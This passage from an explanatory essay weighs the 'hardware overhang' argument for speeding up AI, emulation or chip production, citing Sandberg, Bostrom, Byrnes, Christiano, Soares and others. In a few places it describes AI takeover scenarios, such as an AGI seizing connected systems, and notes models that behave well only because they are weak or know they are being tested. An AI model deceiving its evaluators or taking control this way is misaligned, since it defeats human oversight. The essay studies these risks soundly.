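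That does not refute the case for hurrying. In any scenario where neuroscience or scanning comes last, finishing it sooner means a smaller surplus, whatever the pattern across all the scenarios. But on Sandberg's main figures, this could help in only about 43 percent of scenarios, and in the other 56 percent there was no surplus to reduce.

The percentages also changed a great deal when he used different assumptions about computing.

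| Assumption about computing | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median arrival, if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, growth levels off | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 |
| Alternative data, growth levels off | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 |
| Steady exponential growth | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | 2115 |

The steady exponential growth in the last row was slower than the recent trend. It produced late arrivals with generally mild surpluses, the combination Sandberg had found hard to defend in 2010. He warned readers to take all the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because they mostly combined his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing how the assumptions fit together than for estimating how likely a surplus is.

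### What later writers recommended

Among people who studied AI risk, the hardware argument became one of the standard reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, included it in a list of four. She wrote that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run AIs at far more than human speed by the time somebody has designed them. She and Luke Muehlhauser repeated the point in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), calling the spare hardware a "computing overhang". They recommended prioritizing work that reduces the risks over work that increases them, but did not conclude that people should build AI sooner.

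Advice to hurry was more common in work on emulation. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation seemed safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before fully understanding them might be safer, because the initial population of emulations would be larger. A larger population might help prevent the outcome Hanson feared, in which a few dozen early uploads take almost every job.

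These two recommendations can conflict. If scanning gets far ahead of neuroscience, neuroscience is likely to be the last obstacle, and in Sandberg's simulation that is one way to get an enormous surplus. To follow both recommendations, scientists would have to learn to run the scans soon after making them, before computers had improved much.

Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions also depended on computer security. If people can keep control of their own processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research should make it safer. If processors are easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness may make things worse. Theft would also weaken the protection that scarce hardware offers, since a group with few computers could run its emulations on other people's. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reasons to expect computers to be secure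 enough, and tentatively recommended working towards emulation with open science and open-source software.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was more cautious in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that even if emulation came first, people should expect a second and potentially dangerous transition to fully synthetic AI, because synthetic AI would be more efficient than emulated brains (AISafety.info, *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?*). Anyone who wants to hurry emulation therefore has to count the risks of both transitions. Bostrom thought it was unclear whether the total risk would be lower than the risk if AI came first.

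The second transition, from emulations to synthetic AI, is especially a problem for the overhang argument, because bringing emulation forward to avoid one overhang could create a larger one for AI. An economy full of emulations would presumably have built a huge number of computers to run them. When synthetic AI arrived, its owners might be able to use those computers, and because the AI would be more efficient, they could run even more copies of it than there had been emulations.

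Bostrom also worried that scientists working toward emulation might learn some of the brain's methods before they could copy a whole person, and use those methods to build AI that lacked a human being's values. Sandberg had considered a similar possibility in his 2010 post and thought it would probably be a relatively good thing. If a lack of insight was holding AI back, insights from brain research would bring AI early, while hardware was still scarce. He and Bostrom were concerned with different dangers. A smaller overhang gives people more time to react to a new kind of AI, but it does not make that AI's goals easier to understand.

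A participant in the online discussion *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* went further than Bostrom. The participant was fairly confident that any project able to produce a true human emulation would have had dangerous capabilities some time before, but was much less sure which kind of research would produce them. If dangerous capabilities do come first, it would be hard to use emulation as a safer first step.

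The case for hurrying emulation has also weakened because AI has advanced so much further than emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and that investing in them before AGI is probably not cost-effective. Most of the value comes from a scenario in which a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations then somehow make the world much safer. Hanson had assumed that AI would be harder to build than emulations. If it is easier, people who want to avoid a late, sharp takeoff are left with Sandberg's other suggestion of speeding up AI itself.

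## Which input is sped up: algorithms, spending or chips

Developers can speed up AI by improving algorithms, spending more on existing chips or putting more AI systems to work, while chipmakers can build more factories and design better chips. Any of these might bring AGI forward, but they do not all shrink the overhang. In 2024, Sam Altman was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that a larger supply of chips would bring AGI closer and also increase the overhang, leaving less time both before takeoff and during it.

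### What each kind of speed-up does

Research on algorithms can find a missing method that AGI needs, or it can get the same results from fewer calculations. Finding a missing method sooner fits the overhang argument best, because AGI then arrives before as many chips have accumulated. In the hard world of the earlier example, finishing the software four years sooner cut the number of copies from 1,024 to 256. More efficient software can increase the number of copies. If researchers halve the computing power that each copy needs, but take just as long to find the missing method, AGI arrives no sooner and its owner can run twice as many copies.

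The effects are different if hardware is the last thing needed for AGI. Let R be the computing power a developer needs to train the first AGI, and s the share of the world's suitable chips it can use. AGI arrives when the total computing power of those chips worldwide reaches W = R/s, which is 1/s times as much as the developer is using.

Spending more on existing chips raises s. Suppose the leading developer uses 1 percent of the world's suitable chips and needs 16 times its current computing power to build AGI. If the world's stock doubles every two years and the developer's share stays the same, AGI arrives in eight years, and the world then has 100 times as much hardware as the developer. If the developer immediately quadruples its share to 4 percent, AGI arrives in four years, and the world has only 25 times as much. AGI comes sooner and there is less room to scale it up suddenly, as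 the overhang argument requires.

This works only as long as the developer takes chips from other users. If its orders lead chipmakers to produce more, the stock grows faster and some of the benefit disappears. The developer's share also cannot rise above 100 percent, which limits how much overhang it can use up this way.

More efficient training lowers R instead. AGI arrives sooner, leaving fewer years to prepare, but the world still has 1/s times as much hardware as the developer. If the computing power needed to run a copy falls in the same proportion as R, the world can run exactly as many copies when AGI arrives as it could have if AGI had arrived later, so the overhang, counted in copies, is no smaller.

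New chip factories have a similar drawback. If hardware is the last thing missing, they help the world reach R/s sooner, so AGI arrives earlier with the same stock of chips, and that stock then grows faster during takeoff. If software is the last thing missing, AGI arrives on the same date but with more chips available. Better chip designs have the same effects, and they also let a fixed budget buy more computing power, which allows more organisations to build an AGI.

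New factories and chip designs take years to affect the supply of chips. The discussion of *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, includes examples of the delay. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and took about five years to produce the first chips there. One commenter thought a factory in Taiwan takes two to three years and designing an AI chip takes one and a half to two. The essay's author replied that companies plan their chips well before that detailed design work begins.

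Because of this delay, a factory can speed up takeoff without bringing AGI forward at all. If a company pays for a factory that opens in five years and AGI arrives in four, the new chips come a year into takeoff. A commenter on Lovely's post who was sympathetic to chip investment tried to estimate how much difference they could make. If one copy of an AGI needed $500,000 worth of chips, spending $900 billion a year would add 1.8 million copies annually. After a huge investment in factories, the commenter supposed, the world might buy $2.1 trillion worth a year at $120,000 per copy. That comes to 17.5 million copies a year, about ten times as many. (The commenter arrived at 572 million, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, and conceded that this looked like a kind of fast takeoff.)

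Wider deployment, meaning more use of existing AI systems, changes what the chips are doing when AGI arrives. By itself it doesn't change the arrival date or the number of chips, although it can earn money to buy more. Another commenter argued that wider deployment would make people safer, because if AI agents already manage people's finances, defend computers against attack and do research in physics and biology, the first AGI will have fewer easy advantages to exploit. A third participant objected that an AGI could take control of the billions of connected systems in such a world, whereas an AGI in a world without advanced technology would have only its own computer.

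Chips in use are still part of the overhang, because their owners can load a better model onto them. Running older models on these chips therefore makes the arrival of AGI less sudden only if those models could already do much of what the AGI can do.

| What speeds up | When AGI arrives | Hardware at arrival | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a missing method | Earlier if software is the last obstacle | Less | Smaller |
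| Making algorithms more efficient | Earlier if hardware is the last obstacle | Less if AGI comes earlier | Same or larger, counted in copies |
| Spending on existing chips | Earlier if hardware is the last obstacle | Less, unless chipmakers expand | Smaller, unless chipmakers expand |
| Wider deployment | No direct effect | No direct effect | Same chips, already running weaker AI |
| More factories or better chip designs | Earlier if hardware is the last obstacle, after some years | Same if hardware is the last obstacle, more if software is | Same or larger |

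The table simplifies the choice, because a developer rarely speeds up only one input. A larger training run requires more spending, teaches researchers about algorithms and encourages chipmakers to expand. Its total effect on the overhang depends on which of these effects is largest.

### Speeding up everything at once

The commenter who favored wide deployment thought that if a compute overhang is dangerous, so is an overhang of advanced chip factories or nanotechnology that nobody has built yet. On this view, advancing every technology makes people safer because it leaves less for an AGI to improve.

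Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered this argument with two thought experiments. In one, all the technical, economic and intellectual progress of the next century happens overnight. Extremely powerful AGI would exist in the morning, so takeoff would last one day. Because AGI would arrive about as early as anyone could imagine and takeoff would still be one of the fastest, bringing AGI forward does not always slow takeoff.

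In the other scenario, everyone on Earth falls asleep for twenty years, then resumes where they left off. AGI arrives twenty years later, but no one has made chips or written software in the meantime. Its developers can therefore run as many copies as they could have without the delay, and takeoff is just as fast. (Byrnes noted one exception, since a sleep that began during takeoff would lengthen takeoff by twenty years.) Delaying AGI makes takeoff faster only if something that speeds up takeoff grows during the delay.

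The earlier example illustrates less extreme cases. In it, a fixed budget can pay for one copy in year 0, and takeoff ends when the same budget can pay for 1,024. Suppose each change in pace begins in year 0 and continues through takeoff.

| What changes | AGI arrives | Copies on arrival | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | 32 | 10 years |
| Software progresses twice as fast | Year 5 | About 6 | 15 years |
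| Chips improve twice as fast | Year 10 | 1,024 | None |
| Both go twice as fast | Year 5 | 32 | 5 years |

Only faster work on software gives the result that defenders of the overhang argument want. When chips speed up along with software, AGI arrives five years sooner, the overhang is as large as before, and takeoff is half as long. When only chips speed up, takeoff ends ten years sooner but does not begin any sooner. Byrnes made the general point in the same discussion that an intervention can bring the end of takeoff forward by more than its beginning.

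The argument therefore works only if the bottleneck grows on its own, at a rate that doesn't rise when everything else speeds up. Waiting would add nothing to the overhang if the supply of chips did not grow, and hurrying would remove little or none of it if the supply grew faster whenever AI research sped up. Byrnes thought that most people who expect today's methods to lead to AGI see the number of chips as all or much of the bottleneck. He argued that adding chips as quickly as possible is the last thing these people should do if they want a slow takeoff. The commenter who wanted to push every technology forward then admitted that they had perhaps got "carried away" with the idea.

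If chips are the last obstacle, faster work on software is only a precaution against delay, like the faster scanning that Sandberg recommended for emulation. Developers get a small overhang without giving up any time, but they would have to stop themselves, their investors and their suppliers from responding to the finished software by buying and making more chips.

### The case for speeding up hardware too

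A participant in the same discussion who worked on AI chips made a better case for building more of them. The participant argued that an explosion is dangerous because it releases energy all at once, while a rocket can safely release a great deal of energy over a longer time. Idle chips are like stored explosives. If every new chip instead goes straight into a data center that is training or running AI, developers see how each somewhat larger system behaves before they have the hardware for the next one, so they have a chance to discover dangerous behavior while the systems are still fairly weak.

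The participant compared this with a world in which investors had ignored AI while chips kept improving for twenty years. Computing power would be 256 times cheaper, so an investment that costs $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion. Someone would eventually train a very powerful system on a budget many companies could afford, before anyone had experience with weaker ones.

Byrnes replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the question was whether an AI company should also pay for more chip factories, not whether AI companies should exist. Experience with weaker systems may be a good reason to use existing chips for AI, but developers can gain that experience without adding to the supply. More factories might even leave them less time to learn from each system before they can build the next. The participant who worked on chips conceded that fast enough hardware growth is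 indistinguishable from a sudden jump.

The same participant thought specialised hardware could limit a sudden takeoff. Companies design new AI chips to run transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. These chips do arithmetic at low precision, and the connections between them suit networks of about the present size. An AI with a very different design might run badly on them or not at all. If so, a large stock of these chips would be less dangerous than an equal stock of general-purpose ones.

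This matters most to people who expect AGI to come from a new kind of algorithm, as Byrnes does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he suggests that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that an AI built on it would probably take off extremely sharply even without improving itself. On that view, it would be good to have few chips flexible enough to run the new algorithm. But Byrnes did not think that building more factories for specialised chips would keep flexible chips scarce. The factories' owners could switch to flexible chips if those became more profitable. Even if they did not, the added competition in specialised chips might lead other factories to make more flexible ones. Larger orders for chipmaking machines would also lower costs throughout the industry.

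He compared the plan to building a hundred car factories for a new market in blue cars while trying to limit the number of red ones. The economics are plausible, but he did not estimate the size of the effect. The appeal to specialised chips is also weak if AGI turns out to be an improved transformer, because these are exactly the chips it would need.

Another reason for haste is that chip technology cannot improve forever. Under the long trend known as Moore's law, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations) that fit on a chip at a given price doubled about every two years. According to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, that trend has either already stalled or will soon run into physical limits, depending on the measure. If engineers reach those limits before AGI arrives, an AGI cannot suddenly make chips much better, because people will already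 have made most of the possible improvements.

Making chips as powerful as they can be before AGI arrives removes one possible source of a later jump, but it also lets the owner of the first AGI run more copies on the first day. Whether this makes takeoff more gradual depends on how hard the last improvements are. If an AGI would need years to design better chips and build the factories for them, leaving those improvements undone gives people more time. If it could make the improvements in weeks, making them beforehand would have less effect on the speed of takeoff, because the chips would soon be better anyway.

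A natural end to Moore's law would also weaken the case for scaling AI early. If chips will soon stop getting cheaper, each year of waiting adds less to the overhang, although chipmakers could still increase it by building more of the same chips.

### Slowing chips instead

People who fear an overhang can also try to slow the growth of hardware. Suppose that from year 0 the price-performance of chips doubles every four years instead of every two. AGI still arrives in year 10, when the budget can pay for about 6 copies. That is the same number as when software progresses twice as fast, but people have ten years to prepare instead of five, and takeoff lasts 30 years instead of 15. In this simple model, slowing chips is better than speeding up software in every respect that matters to the overhang argument.

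If hardware is the last obstacle to AGI, slower chip production also delays AGI. The premises about unused hardware therefore support slowing chip production at least as well as they support building AGI early. Anyone who prefers building AGI early needs a further reason, such as that nobody could slow the chip industry in practice or that doing so would cost too much.

Bostrom saw several advantages in slower hardware progress, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book. With less hardware, machine intelligence would arrive later, and its builders would have to understand it better because they could rely less on brute force. The smaller overhang would also slow an intelligence explosion. In his 2010 post, Sandberg mentioned the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that.

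*Slowing Moore's Law*, by the writer Gwern, considers how someone might slow chip progress, though for a reason other than reducing the overhang. Whole brain emulation probably needs far more computing power than a well-designed AGI, so slower chips would make AGI more likely to come first. Some people want that because they think emulations would be dangerous and hard to trust. Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation seemed safer if it came sooner, so they would have reason to oppose slowing chip progress.

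Gwern proposed regulating chip factories because there are few of them. Fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips. Twenty companies could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the most advanced ones of around 2012. A factory's cost had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to about $5 billion in 2010, and Gwern thought it might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. Governments could restrict such large and conspicuous buildings, although Gwern thought small groups such as terrorists would find them hard to attack.

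If strict rules drove companies to build many small factories instead, progress might also slow. Chipmakers keep costs down by producing in enormous quantities and learning from past production. Small factories would lose much of this advantage, so chips would cost more.

Gwern also considered whether anyone could slow such a durable trend. Moore's law had held for around sixty years, but nobody had seriously tried to stop it, and governments had subsidised it. Countries have occasionally given up valuable technologies, as Japan did when its rulers suppressed firearms in the Tokugawa era. Still, Gwern did not claim that slowing chips would be right. More expensive computing power would hurt poor countries and businesses that depend on cheap chips, and slower economic growth leads to deaths.

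Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, was much more willing to accept that drawback in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026). Knaan Harpaz wants governments to halt the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters, mainly by controlling the machines that print the finest circuits. A single Dutch company makes those machines. An advanced chip factory would be much harder to hide than a data center because it costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and uses a great deal of electricity. Knaan Harpaz acknowledges that the halt could cost trillions of dollars and would disrupt medical imaging, weather modeling and other scientific work.

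Existing chips would stay in use after a halt in production. Knaan Harpaz expects a halt to limit the size of future training runs, but admits that the present stock might already be enough for dangerous ones. Algorithms would also keep improving. If the computing power needed per copy halves every two years, a frozen stock of chips can run 32 times as many copies after ten years. That is far fewer than the 1,024 copies in the earlier example, where chips improved too, but it is still an overhang. The overhang could grow if production restarted suddenly, so Knaan Harpaz wants governments to lift the restrictions in small steps, which would require them to keep control of the supply for years after the halt ended.

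Some proposals to pause AI include hardware for the same reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander writes that pausing large training runs might slow algorithms a little but would not slow hardware at all. Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, thought a global, well-enforced pause could greatly reduce risk if it also covered developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. He was less sure about pausing training only in the West, partly because development might catch up quickly afterward using a larger stock of chips.

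Restrictions would also take time to work. A commenter on the essay about chip production policy estimated in 2025 that export controls on finished chips could begin to affect AI models in about two years, and controls on chipmaking equipment in about five. If AGI arrives before the equipment controls take effect, they can slow only the later part of takeoff.

A company can speed up its own research without anyone's permission, but it cannot slow global chip production by itself. That may explain why speeding up AI research appeals more to developers than to governments, which have some power over factories and trade. A developer worried about an overhang can still decline to finance new chip factories, which would not require it to build AGI any sooner.

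## Giving up time now for more time later

Building AGI early leaves less time to prepare, but according to premise 4, the extra time during takeoff is worth more. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz wrote a detailed defence of this idea in 2023, though neither worked at OpenAI or was fully convinced. They wanted to reconstruct the reasoning behind Altman's sentence well enough that he would recognise it as his own, so that critics could answer the real argument.

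They agreed that a slow takeoff would be better later than sooner, so their case also depends on a slow takeoff being more likely if AGI comes soon, and on a year during takeoff being worth more than a year before it.

### Why a year during takeoff might be worth more

Hadshar and Lintz thought it plausible that the overhang was small in 2023 and would be larger later. A new computing technology or a rush of investment could suddenly increase the supply of chips. Like Altman, they expected developers to find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon.

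Hadshar and Lintz gave several reasons why time during takeoff is valuable. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, and might do most of their useful work then. Legislators tend to respond to problems they can already see, and they need time to draft, pass and enforce new rules. Everyone else would have time to find good uses for AI and learn to resist its harmful effects. They compared this to coevolution, in which two species adapt to each other.

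Researchers might also use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example by having GPT-5 help align GPT-6. This depends more on the continuity of progress than on its speed, because an AI would be of little help in aligning a vastly more capable successor. In the discussion of *A note about differential technological development*, an essay by Nate Soares, one participant imagined reaching "alignment escape velocity", at which researchers always have safety methods ready before anyone builds the systems that need them. The participant thought that in practice this would probably require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they knew how to align. A long takeoff would give developers time to reach such an agreement, but they might use that time to compete instead.

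AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the arguments against slowing down. If safety work is most useful just before somebody builds a risky system, the best plan might be to get close to dangerous AI quickly. Whether that plan is best also depends on how much late time people gain for each early year they give up.

### The break-even point

Suppose developers reach the next level of AI sooner than they otherwise would, by A years. Let x be the carry-over fraction, the share of that speed-up that carries over to the arrival of dangerous AI. If x is 0.5, reaching the next level two years sooner makes dangerous AI arrive one year sooner.

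In the simplest case, systems close to dangerous ability also arrive A years sooner, so people lose A years of early time. The late period, from when those systems arrive until dangerous ones do, starts A years sooner but ends only xA years sooner, so it grows by (1 − x)A years.

If an early year is worth E and a late year is worth L, the exchange pays when

(1 − x)A × L > A × E, or L/E > 1/(1 − x).

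The size of the speed-up cancels out. It affects how much people gain or lose, but not which of the two happens.

For example, suppose nearly dangerous systems are due in six years and dangerous ones in ten. Developers hurry, and nearly dangerous systems arrive in four years instead. If x is 0.5, dangerous ones arrive in nine. People lose two of the six years before nearly dangerous systems arrive, and the period between nearly dangerous and dangerous systems grows from four years to five. This makes people safer only if the year gained in the later period is worth more than the two lost from the earlier one.

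| Carry-over fraction (x) | Late time gained per early year lost | Total time lost per early year lost | A late year must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | None | 1 early year |
| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 0.2 years | 1.25 early years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 2 early years |
| 0.9 | 0.1 years | 0.9 years | 10 early years |
| 1 | None | 1 year | The exchange never pays |

If x is greater than 1, the late period gets shorter too, and people lose time in both periods.

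*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued against speeding up AI to remove overhangs. A commenter described two extreme cases that illustrate the formula. In one, somebody presses a button that completes half of all the remaining research at once, and then no research happens until the rest of the world would have caught up. AGI arrives on the same date as it would have otherwise, so x is 0, but people spend half of the wait with much stronger systems to study. In the other case, an overhang is the only thing keeping developers from AGI. Using it up sooner brings AGI sooner by the same amount, so x is 1 and nobody gains any time.

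Conjecture illustrated its argument with an exponential curve, on which a small gain today leads to catastrophe much earlier. Another commenter objected that the "small" gain in the drawing took up a third to a half of all the time remaining. On an exponential curve, moving ahead by a year brings every later milestone exactly one year closer. The harm therefore does not compound, contrary to what Conjecture had suggested, but hurrying does not add any time later either.

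### Christiano's estimate

Christiano suggested a rough value of 0.5 for x in a comment on the same essay. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring overall timelines forward by half a year. Investors raise their spending gradually, chips take time to improve, and companies need time to train researchers and build products. Better AI can speed all this up, but probably by less than a year. At x = 0.5, late years have to be worth twice as much as early ones for people to break even.

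He used the figure to support only the weak conclusion that haste loses less time than it seems to. A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's essay reached a similar figure, also unmeasured, by considering a pause instead of haste. The reader guessed that if better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress, pausing work on algorithms for six months now would mean losing about three months later.

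Christiano also imagined OpenAI's GPT-3 appearing in 2010 instead of 2020. He thought the world might then have reached early-2023 AI capabilities in about 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years, so the carry-over fraction would again be 0.5, at least for that part of the path. People would have had about eight years with systems between those two levels, rather than less than three.

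Christiano thought late years were worth significantly more than early ones, because governments and companies will spend more on safety as the danger gets closer and the research will become more useful. He guessed that most of the safety community's work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although the difference would be smaller on average. If the factor of ten applied to everything people do with their time, and x were 0.5, people would gain five times as much from faster progress as they lost. He nevertheless thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, but said he might well change his mind in retrospect if good safety work turned out not to have started until stronger systems existed.

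His estimate also doesn't specify when the extra time would come. The break-even formula assumes that developers keep their whole lead until nearly dangerous systems arrive. But if a one-year lead eventually shrinks to half a year, much of the shrinking may happen soon, while systems are only slightly better than today's. If the lead is down to 0.6 years when nearly dangerous systems appear, people have lost 0.6 years of early time and will gain only 0.1 years of late time, so a late year must be worth six early ones to break even. If the lead is already half a year by then, they gain no late time.

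By this reasoning, speeding up AI progress long before AI becomes dangerous adds little time later, when the danger is close. Christiano could still be right that faster progress did more good before GPT-3 than after, because he thought the years before GPT-3 were worth very little, so even a small gain in later time could have outweighed losing them.

### The value of a longer late period

An extra year probably matters less if the late period is already long. One commenter on Soares's essay allowed for this by valuing doublings instead of years. The commenter guessed that each doubling of the time between people understanding the basic shape of what will lead to AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence might be worth about 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future.

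This can be compared very roughly with McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Suppose developers hurry, dangerous AI arrives a year sooner, and the interval still becomes a year longer. If the interval would have been four years, it grows by about a third of a doubling, which lowers the risk by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, much less than the one point added by losing a year of research. If it would have been only six months, it triples, which lowers the risk by 0.8 to 1.6 points. On these guesses, the exchange makes most sense for people who think takeoff would otherwise be very short.

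Another participant thought the interval would probably be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. For example, a program that tested and recombined many designs might produce a superintelligence without anyone knowing why it worked. People would then have little chance to study the system's important features in advance, even if its weaker predecessors had existed for years.

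Another question in the same discussion was why the work of safety-minded developers would lengthen the interval at all, since their research might bring its end forward by as much as its beginning. This amounts to asking why x should be less than 1, and the answer depends on whether the other causes of progress would continue at the same pace regardless of that research.

### Whether the late period has already begun

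If newer models make safety researchers much more productive, that would support the claim that late years are worth more, but the available evidence is indirect. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AI systems can now often complete very large software engineering tasks if the results are easy and cheap to check. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed at such tasks about half the time, even when they would take a person years or decades.

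Safety researchers write a lot of software, for instance to run experiments or test how models behave, so these systems should speed up that part of their work. But Redwood's author was describing tasks that need few new ideas, and did not measure progress in safety research. It is much harder to tell whether a model behaves well because it has the goals its designers intended or because it has worked out that they are testing it. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person may help researchers run more tests without helping them much to interpret the results.

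The same author put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. If that is roughly right, systems close to dangerous ability could be two years away or might already exist. Researchers have not agreed on what sign would mark the start of the late period.

The argument works only while there is early time left to give up. Once the late period has begun, a developer who hurries gives up late years and gains fewer late years in return. A year lost is then worth about as much as a year gained, so any carry-over fraction above zero makes the exchange a loss. A person could therefore have been right to welcome faster progress in 2015 and be right to oppose it now, while holding the same view of overhang.

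People who think late time is especially valuable can also try to get more of it by slowing down when it comes. If all the leading developers slowed down together then, the late period would last longer and nobody would have lost any time beforehand. Soares doubted that they would manage this. He expected several groups to make the same discoveries at about the same time, and researchers to publish important insights or fail to protect them from theft. He also expected excited people to persuade themselves that it was safe to continue. These are good reasons not to rely on a late slowdown, but they also make it less likely that people would use a longer takeoff well.

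### Work that takes years however many people do it

Soares's main objection is that some alignment work has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers cannot replace calendar time. In his simplified illustration, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

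If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time for the four long pieces. If developers bring AGI two years closer, researchers cannot finish the long pieces, even if the exchange lets them complete all 900 years of the other work. Soares thought that people who justify AI research by its benefits for alignment often make this mistake, using up scarce calendar time to get more of the work that many people could do at once.

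Soares named Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of slow work. In such cases somebody may have to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes the first to see a problem clearly are a new generation, who learned the older concepts as students and were young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he wrote, five years will not be enough, however many talented people join the field near the end.

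The break-even formula does not capture this, because it assumes late time can replace early time. Whether researchers can finish work that can start today depends on the total time until dangerous AI, which falls by xA. In Soares's example, there is only one year to spare. However valuable the late years are, the work cannot be finished if developers reach the next level more than two years sooner when x is 0.5, or more than five years sooner when x is 0.2.

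Sequential work can also be a reason for haste if it can't start until nearly dangerous systems exist. Suppose a study needs such systems and takes five years. In the earlier example, the late period lasted four years without hurry and five with it, so researchers could complete the study only if developers had hurried. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the slowest necessary work is. Soares expects it to be theory about minds and goals, which people can do now. Hadshar and Lintz's argument is strongest if the slowest work consists of experiments on powerful systems.

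One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually hard to divide among many people. Engineers can split up their work more easily, as fast technological progress in wartime suggests. Another participant replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that many engineers could help once somebody did.

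More researchers can be useful even before then. If they try different ideas, the best one is likely to be better than it would have been with fewer people. But it may still take several years to tell whether each idea works.

Research that makes AI more powerful may also have steps that must happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how such limits would affect progress after AI systems take over research. Depending on how strict the limits are, they could slow an explosion in technological progress or prevent one. AI researchers might partly get around them by choosing experiments better, which could also help safety research.

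Premise 4 depends on which kind of research has more of these steps. Another of Soares's readers thought AGI might need only larger versions of existing systems and some experiments with small changes, while alignment might need exceptionally good thinking. In that case, extra time during takeoff would be worth less than it appears, because much of the slow work on alignment would have to start long before takeoff.

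### Learning from stronger systems

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares question whether experience with stronger systems teaches people to control them. They say that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. Growing more of them as early as possible does not solve that problem. They doubt that confronting smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible would lead people to develop the necessary engineering discipline.

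Hadshar and Lintz collected several reasons to be more hopeful. Language models learn a lot about human preferences from the text they train on, so developers may find them easier to align than systems that learn only by trying to win games. Checking alignment research may be much easier than doing it, and a fairly limited AI might help. If progress is continuous, each system could help align a slightly stronger one, without any single step being very dangerous. They did not think they had the technical expertise to judge how strong these reasons are.

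Experience has helped engineers in other fields, and safety methods probably can't be tested without a system to test them on. But experience is useful only when people can notice a failure, survive it and work out what caused it. If an AI behaves well only because it is still too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, its developers may draw the wrong conclusion from years of good behavior.

Gaining this experience can also be dangerous. Conjecture pointed out that developers have no theory for determining which capabilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in the next, and discovering it now means future models will include it sooner. Conjecture compares each advance to rolling a die that is more heavily loaded against humanity each time. This is a good objection to counting all late time as safe study time. If each late year carries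 a chance of catastrophe, a longer late period adds more risk as well as more research.

### A side effect against the direct effect

Faster AI development directly reduces the time people have. A slower takeoff is a side effect that depends on how investors, chipmakers and other developers respond. Side effects sometimes outweigh direct ones, but it is reasonable to want good evidence before acting as if they will.

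Conjecture staff wrote in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the case for any such speed-up should be overwhelming, not just plausible. Companies and researchers who advance AI can expect money, publications and prestige, so they have a motive to find arguments for doing so. A single group can also go ahead without asking anyone else, so the most optimistic group may decide for everybody.

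A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did not recognise this description of the incentives, having mostly felt pressure to work on safety and to avoid making AI more capable. The commenter thought people should argue directly about the size of the costs and benefits, with equations and numbers, instead of demanding a higher standard of proof. The writers from Conjecture replied that more equations would not be a good use of their time, since nobody has a detailed enough model of progress.

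A reader of Hadshar and Lintz's essay gave numbers for two possible worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so hurrying lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the other, overhangs have a large effect and alignment is only moderately difficult, so hurrying raises the chance from 5 percent to 50 percent. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying raises the average chance from 3 percent to 25 percent.

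Almost all of that gain comes from the jump from 5 percent to 50, for which the reader gave no evidence. The comparison also leaves out worlds in which overhangs have little effect and people could solve alignment if they had enough years. Hurrying could do far more harm there than in a world that is almost certainly lost already. So the numbers help show where the disagreement is, but they are too speculative to settle it.

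### More time, but more developers

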